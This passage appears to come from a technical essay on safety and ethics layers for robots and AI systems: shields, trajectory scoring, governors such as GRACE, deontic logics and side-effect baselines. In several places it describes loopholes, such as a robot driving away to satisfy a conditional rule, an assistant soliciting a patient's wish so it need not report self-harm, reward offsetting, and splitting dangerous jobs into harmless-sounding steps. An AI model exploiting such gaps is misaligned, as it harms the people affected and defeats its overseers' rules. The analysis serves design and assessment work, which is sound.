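A shield's guarantee holds only if its model allows for everything people might do. In the example, the shield lets the robot move from one step away to two while the person is three steps from the hole. If she then runs and covers two steps in one turn, she is at the edge and the robot cannot get back in time. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) considers only runs that start in winning states, since no strategy can ensure safety from any other state. A robot among people also needs a rule for those other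 states, such as taking the lowest-risk action, because the person might still stop by herself.

The number of situations can also become unmanageable. Dividing the e-pucks' arena into 5-centimetre squares gives 1,584 positions. One robot and one person can then occupy about 2.5 million combinations of positions, and a second person raises this to about 4 billion, without counting anyone's speed or heading. The computation happens in advance, so it does not have to fit into half a second. Alshiekh and colleagues also point out that the model can leave out anything irrelevant to the safety rule, as the example does by using two distances instead of everyone's exact position.

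The worst-case version can be far too cautious. It would keep the robot no farther from its place than the person is from the hole, even if she had sat reading all afternoon. With two people near holes at opposite ends of a building, W might be empty, and the shield would have no action to allow. Batzorig and colleagues cite newer shields for groups of agents that reduce such caution by recomputing the restrictions while the agents operate.

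These drawbacks may be acceptable for a robot with a duty to rescue, because a shield prevents the robot from losing its ability to help and needs no record of the past. A shield is much less useful against a robot that manoeuvres into a situation where its rules permit an action they would otherwise forbid. A shield built from the governor's existing prohibitions would let the aircraft chase a convoy into the kill zone, because the aircraft could still hold fire at every point, which the prohibitions allow.

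### Adding up deviations over time

Batzorig and colleagues' alternative, *mechanical conscience*, scores the robot's behaviour over a period. Each norm *i* has a function φᵢ that is zero or positive when the robot meets the norm and negative when it does not. The further below zero it is, the worse the breach. The deviation at time *t* is

Dₜ = the sum over all norms of αᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the weight of norm *i*. The cumulative total, which they call *mechanical guilt*, is

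G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀDₜ₌ᵀ

where T is the last time step and γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

Suppose a robot should stay 0.5 metres from people but spends ten time steps at 0.4 metres. A check that tolerated errors of up to 0.2 metres would pass every step. With a weight of 1 and no discount, the breaches would add up to 1.0, and a supervisor could set an alarm threshold below that. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the tenth breach would count for only 39 per cent as much as the first. Giving the oldest breaches the most weight seems an odd choice for monitoring a robot that runs all day.

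The total can include only breaches of a norm. If the only norm is that nobody should be in the hole, a robot that drives out of reach adds nothing to its total until the person falls. The chase adds nothing either, unless somebody writes a norm about chasing. For the rescue, a designer could borrow from the shield and set φ = *h* − *r*. The total would then start to rise as soon as the robot left W, when someone could still intervene.

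The part of the system that corrects the robot's actions does not use the total. It replaces the controller's proposed action *p* with the action *u* that minimises

(u − p)² + η × D(u)

where D(u) is the deviation that *u* would cause now and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 2 metres per second and a norm with weight 1 limits it to 1. With η at 1, the filter chooses 1.5, which still breaks the limit. It chooses 1 only if η is at least 2. An assessor who finds a filter of this kind should therefore check η as carefully as the norms.

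Batzorig and colleagues also define a version that weighs the task's reward against predicted deviations over future steps. It could detect the loss of a rescue in advance, but it would need the same forecasts as a consequence engine, and someone would have to choose how far ahead it looked.

They tested the idea on four simulated agents crossing a shared space to reach random goals. A near-collision was any moment when two agents were less than 0.15 units apart. The table gives the averages over 200 runs.

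| Norms in force | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Mechanical guilt (no norms = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own conduct | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Also the distance between each pair | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Also a penalty for deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from adding a norm about the distance between agents. A filter that judged single actions could use the same norm, and the test does not compare such a filter with scoring whole trajectories. It therefore shows that the choice of norms matters but gives no evidence that scoring trajectories prevents more harm. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to compare their method with shields and ethical governors and try it on physical robots.

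### What current systems evaluate

The newest designs differ in how much behaviour they judge at once. GRACE, a governor for AI systems of almost any design, comes closest to judging trajectories (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*). Its *moral module* applies rules to the current observations and lists the permitted types of behaviour, such as reporting a risk of harm. The AI system picks an action that fits one of these types, and a *guard* blocks any action that does not.

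In GRACE, each type of behaviour is a logical formula about a sequence of actions and the states that follow them. The verdict therefore concerns a trajectory, but the guard enforces it one basic action at a time. For example, the guard has to determine whether dialling a particular number belongs to a permitted sequence. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings it can give only a probable answer, and note that it may amount to a shield that enforces moral constraints.

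The triggering conditions take less account of future events than the verdicts do. In the paper's hypothetical example, a therapy assistant starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves. The privacy rule covers the patient's location, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects, and the system adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over the privacy rule. If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with the rule to follow the patient's wishes. Neither has priority, so the assistant may either report the danger or respect the wish.

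An assistant could exploit this by asking the patient whether they would prefer it to stay out of the matter. A "yes" would count as an explicit wish, and the assistant would no longer have to make the report. None of the example's rules distinguishes a wish the assistant prompted from one the patient volunteered, but a developer could record the difference in the internal state that the moral module keeps between messages. Jahn and colleagues had two proof-of-concept programs, one for a system that learns by trial and error and one for language models. They were still developing the full version and had not yet measured how reliably it enforces its rules.

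The governor for robot arms by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut evaluates a whole task from its written description. They deliberately left the detection of physical hazards to other safety systems, so the governor gives "move the tray to the table" the same score whether or not a child is standing beside the table. It also scores each description separately. Someone could divide a dangerous job into steps that each sound harmless, and the published algorithm would not evaluate those steps together. The paper calls the design neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit logic, but the algorithm's only explicit logic is the comparison with a threshold.

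Google DeepMind's robot constitutions are lists of rules in ordinary language that a language model applies. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents methods for generating such rules and amending them automatically. It also presents ASIMOV, a set of test questions separate from the DARPA programme of the same name, which the researchers used to compare several models. They found that automatic amendment tends to make the rules more general and can bring the models' answers closer to the desired ones.

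Even with a constitution, how much of the robot's behaviour the model judges depends on the text and images the developer supplies. These could cover one instruction, a list of planned steps or everything the robot has done that day. A good score on the benchmark shows that a model can judge the situations in the benchmark's questions, but not that a robot will give it a full description of its own situation. A tester can check whether omissions matter by giving the model two accounts of the same scene, only one of which includes the robot's earlier moves. If the robot drove someone into a corner and the model's verdict changes only when the account mentions this, the robot's software must supply that history every time.

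## Writing the robot's own influence into its rules

Instead of lengthening the layer's forecast, a designer can change the rule so that the robot's own actions help determine its obligations. Logicians and machine-learning researchers have worked out many parts of this approach, but none appears to have run on a physical robot.

### How driving away satisfies the rule

Suppose a care-home robot unlocks the cellar door to fetch a box from a shelf just inside. The door opens onto steep stairs, and some residents wander. The robot can lock a door only while standing at it, and locking takes a minute. Its programmer therefore writes: "If the robot stays at the unlocked door for the next minute (C), it locks the door in that minute (A)." The robot's next errand is in the kitchen.

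In ordinary logic, "if C, then A" is true whenever C is false or A is true, so only one of the robot's three options breaks the rule.

| What the robot does in the next minute | C | A | Standard score | Score with extra credit for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the door | True | True | 1 | 2 |
| Waits without locking it | True | False | 0 | 0 |
| Drives to the kitchen | False | False | 1 | 1 |

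The scores come from the review by Bloem and colleagues of tools that construct programs from specifications of this form. Driving away and locking the door get the same standard score. The other scheme gives extra credit for A whether or not C holds, so a program that maximised this score would lock the door. Driving away still scores higher than waiting under this scheme, although a waiting robot stands between the residents and the stairs.

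Bloem and colleagues also describe a "best effort" requirement. Applied to the cellar door, it would let the robot make C false only if every way of getting the door locked would also make C false. The robot can lock the door without leaving, so it has to stay. If the lock jams, nothing the robot does will get the door locked, so it may leave. A stricter requirement, that the robot must never make C false, would keep it beside the jammed lock indefinitely.

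The duty also needs a deadline. In one of the review's examples, a program must answer every request, on the assumption that its users will keep making requests forever but never repeat one before getting an answer. If the program never answers, the users cannot do both. One remedy requires the program to meet its duty for as long as the users have met the assumption. This works if each answer is due at the next step, but not if it is due "eventually", because then it is never late. A duty to lock the cellar door "at some point" has the same weakness.

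### Comparing only the futures in which the robot stays

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas define conditional obligation by comparing possible futures instead of using "if C, then A". They use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which represents the future as a tree where each branch is a complete history with a value. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the robot has taken it. One action beats another if it is better whatever the other agents do. The robot ought to bring about A if every unbeaten action guarantees A.

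With a condition C, the logic makes this comparison only over the histories in which C holds, so an action with no such history drops out. If Best(C) is the set of actions that are still unbeaten, then

O(A / C) is true if every action in Best(C) guarantees A

where O(A / C) means "given C, the robot ought to bring about A". Suppose the designer's values favour punctual errands.

| Action | Value | Compared over all futures | Compared over futures in which the robot stays |
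|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 8 | Beaten | Best |
| Wait without locking it | 3 | Beaten | Beaten |
| Drive to the kitchen | 10 | Best | Left out |

If the robot stays, it ought to lock the door, but when all futures are considered it ought to drive away, so it still has an incentive to leave. The designer has to change the values to remove that incentive. Deducting 5 whenever the robot leaves a door unlocked and unattended would reduce the value of driving away to 5, and the robot would then have an unconditional duty to lock the door.

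For the robot to have a duty to lock the door, the deduction has to apply to the unlocked door itself, not just to an accident. Suppose the designer instead deducts 100 only if a resident falls. Locking is then better if a resident comes past, and driving away is better if nobody does. Neither action is better in both cases, so both remain unbeaten and the robot has no duty to lock the door. A risk of serious harm is therefore not enough to create a duty in this logic.

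The wording of C also matters. If C describes only the present, as in "the robot is at an unlocked door now", it is true in every possible future. The comparison then excludes none of them, and the robot may drive away as before.

A must also be something the robot can guarantee. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked whether a model of a car merging onto a highway had an obligation to avoid collisions, given that no collision ever happens. The obligation failed in every state except the one in which the car had given up trying to merge, even though it sounds trivially true. In the other states, none of the car's actions guaranteed safety, because another driver could always hit it. In the care home, the robot cannot guarantee that it will lock the door if a nurse might call it away halfway through, so the conditional duty disappears. The designer could instead require the robot to start locking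 the door.

A robot that disobeys may lose its duty. *Algorithmic Ethics* gives a counterexample in which an agent ought to do something eventually but acts against that duty. At the next moment it no longer has the duty, although it could still comply. This happens because the logic recalculates the best actions from the agent's new situation. Once the robot is in the kitchen, going back may take so long that carrying on has the higher value. The paper proves that some duties carry over if the agent has acted optimally so far. Others carry over if the values make compliance the best choice for as long as it is possible, and a designer would have to set the values that way.

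The researchers wrote a model checker in Python and ran it on a simplified model of a highway controller, not on a vehicle. It checks whether the model's values imply an obligation, not whether the car fulfils it. In a modified version of the model, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When the researchers changed the values so that refusing to yield counted as optimal, that obligation disappeared. An assessor given such a result should therefore ask who chose the values and why.

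### Duties that last until the door is locked

If a duty is to remain after the robot drives away, the duty has to be stored as a separate fact. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, treat duties as effects of actions, just as an open door is an effect of opening it. They use the situation calculus, a logical language that represents each situation as the sequence of actions that led to it. They had legal contracts in mind, but their running example is an agent that unlocks a door and then has to get it locked again.

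An action can create a duty, end one or leave existing duties alone. The rule that carries a duty forward is

Oblg(F, s) ∧ ¬Φ(F, a, s) → Oblg(F, do(a, s))

Here Oblg(F, s) means F is obligatory in situation s, Φ(F, a, s) means F will be true after action a, and do(a, s) is the situation after that action. In words, if the agent has a duty to make something true and its next action doesn't do so, the duty continues. The table extends the paper's example with a trip to the kitchen.

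| Action | Duty to get the door locked | Duty to notify the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the door | None | None |
| Unlocks it | Starts | None |
| Drives to the kitchen | Continues | None |
| Drives back | Continues | None |
| Locks the door | Ends | Starts |
| Notifies the manager | None | Ends |

The formalism improves on the programmer's original rule by making the robot's presence at the door a precondition of the act of locking rather than a condition of the duty. A robot in the kitchen therefore still has the duty and must drive back to fulfil it.

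To use this approach, a designer would write down, for each duty, the fact that ends it and the actions that make that fact true. Any other action, such as starting another errand or turning the camera away, would leave the duty in place. The fact needs careful wording so that the robot can't make it true without fulfilling the duty. "The door is locked" would be true even if the robot had locked a resident in the cellar, so "the door is locked and nobody is inside" would be better. If a nurse may release the robot from its duty, the designer has to add the release as a separate action.

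The paper's example shows why someone should check these lists. In the printed axiom for "locked", pressing the door's button makes the fact false, but unlocking the door does not. Under this axiom, the door still counts as locked after the agent unlocks it, so the next action, even driving away, ends the duty. This is surely a slip, because in the text the duty lasts until the agent locks the door. A programmer who copied the axioms as printed would reproduce the evasion that the carrying-forward rule should prevent. Adding "unlock" to the actions that make "locked" false would fix the axiom.

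This work has not been implemented. Kalala and colleagues plan an interpreter that could check such specifications automatically. They also leave violations to future work, including secondary duties that start when an agent fails to fulfill the first one, such as warning the staff about a door the robot couldn't lock. The carrying-forward rule has no deadline, so a robot could delay its return all day without breaking the rule.

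Another gap is that the duty falls on whoever performs the action, so a robot that asked a visitor to unlock the cellar would have no duty to lock it afterwards. To close this gap, the software needs to record what the robot caused as well as what it did.

### Who unlocked the door?

One way to build such a record is to compare what happened with a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened if the robot had behaved differently. If the door is unlocked but is locked in the baseline, the robot caused it to be unlocked. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes three baselines for a related purpose, discouraging learning programs from disrupting their surroundings.

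- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in the last step only.

A designer could also compare the robot with a *default routine* known to be safe. Suppose the care-home robot's routine is to lock every door behind itself and lock the cellar at ten each night. The door was locked when the robot started its shift and is unlocked now. The table's answers for the stepwise baseline are for software that makes the comparison at every step and keeps any positive result until someone locks the door. Wrong answers are in bold.

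| What happened | Is the robot responsible? | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise, with a log | Default routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot unlocked the door and drove away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse unlocked it in the afternoon | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| The robot unlocked it, but a second robot would otherwise have done so moments later and left it open | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | **No** |
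| The robot set a timer that unlocked it ten minutes later | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| A nurse left it unlocked and the robot skipped its ten o'clock round | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes |

Comparison with the starting state attributes every change since the robot's shift began to the robot. The result is correct for the missed round only by coincidence, because the robot would also have counted as responsible at nine o'clock.

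The inaction baseline fails when somebody else would have done the same thing. If each of the two robots would have unlocked the door without the other, neither counts as responsible under this baseline, so neither has a duty to lock it.

The stepwise baseline avoids this because it is applied only at the moment of unlocking, but it depends on the log. A minute later, doing nothing in the last step would have left the door just as unlocked, so software without a log would not attribute the unlocking to the robot even in the simplest case. The baseline also doesn't catch the timer's effect, because setting the timer changes nothing about the door at that step. Krakovna and colleagues describe a remedy for such delayed effects, in which the software simulates the future from both the actual state and the baseline, with the agent idle in each. Their example is a vase that an agent puts on a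 conveyor belt and that breaks two steps later. For the timer, the simulations would have to cover at least ten minutes.

Comparing the robot with an idle one can't reveal a failure to act. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline partly because it doesn't penalize doing nothing. That suits a robot with no duties, but a robot that never made its ten o'clock round would also go unpenalized. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of a program driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. They suggest that experts could write a safe default, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

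Even an idle robot can influence people by being there. The nurse may have left the cellar unlocked because she expected the robot to lock it, and she would have locked it herself if the home had no robot. An earlier definition of the inaction baseline, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to Armstrong and Levinstein, accounts for this influence because it assumes that the agent was never deployed.

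No single baseline gives the right answer in all five cases, but two together do. Comparison with the stepwise log shows the effects of what the robot did, provided the simulations are long enough to include the timer, and comparison with the default routine shows the effects of what it failed to do. The designer can hold the robot responsible if either comparison shows an effect. The comparison should cover only the facts that appear in the rules, such as whether the door is locked, because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, almost any action in a chaotic environment makes the whole world differ from what it would otherwise have been.

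A robot's influence on people is harder to account for than its effect on doors. To decide whether the robot caused a visitor to unlock the cellar, the software would have to predict whether she would have unlocked it without being asked. Similarly, it would have to predict what route a convoy would have taken if an aircraft had not chased it.

*Algorithmic Ethics* contains a test of responsibility that needs no default. An agent "deliberately sees to it" that something happens if its action guarantees the result and the result was not inevitable. The robot that turned the key meets this test, but the robot that asked the visitor doesn't, because she could have refused.

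Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the test to criticise rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division, which make a car responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. They argue that the rules would let a car facilitate a crash between two other cars, for instance by braking repeatedly. The criticism is sound, but the test is poorly suited to it. Repeated braking makes a crash behind the car more likely but rarely guarantees one, so a car could often brake this way without "deliberately seeing to" a crash.

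### What the robot does with the record

The choice of baseline also affects the robot's behaviour if the designer turns the record into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues subtract one from the agent's reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

where β sets the weight of the penalty. They trained simple learning agents in small simulated grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Penalties based on the starting state led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise change the world by eating it. A care-home robot with this penalty would have a reason to lock a door that a nurse had opened on purpose.

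In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With the inaction baseline, the agent could collect the reward and then put the vase back to avoid a penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Researchers call this *offsetting*. The care-home equivalent is a robot that locks the cellar at ten, gets its reward and then unlocks it again. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it.

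But some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind may then knock over a vase indoors. The stepwise baseline, with simulations of the future, penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Shutting the door afterwards would save the vase but not reduce the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. Under the same penalty, the care-home robot would have no reason to lock the cellar after fetching its box.

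Lindner and colleagues propose that an agent should undo the steps it took to reach its goal, but not the goal itself. If the robot unlocked the cellar to fetch the box, it should lock the cellar again. If its task is to lock the cellar for the night, it should leave the door locked. They call offsetting an unsolved problem, and none of the baselines they reviewed distinguishes the goal from the steps towards it.

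Undoing a step can also cause harm. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that the inaction baseline encourages an agent to reverse its earlier actions as far as possible, regardless of any harm this may do. For example, a robot that relocks a cellar it unlocked earlier could trap a resident who has since gone down there.

A designer can avoid these incentives by using the record to start duties, not to calculate penalties. If the record showed that the robot had caused the door to be unlocked, with its own key or through a visitor, the robot would have a duty to get it locked. That duty would last until the door was locked with nobody inside, even if the robot drove away. If this had not happened within, say, five minutes, the robot would have to call a nurse. Nobody appears to have built this combination, but each part is simple enough to test in simulation with the five cases in the table.
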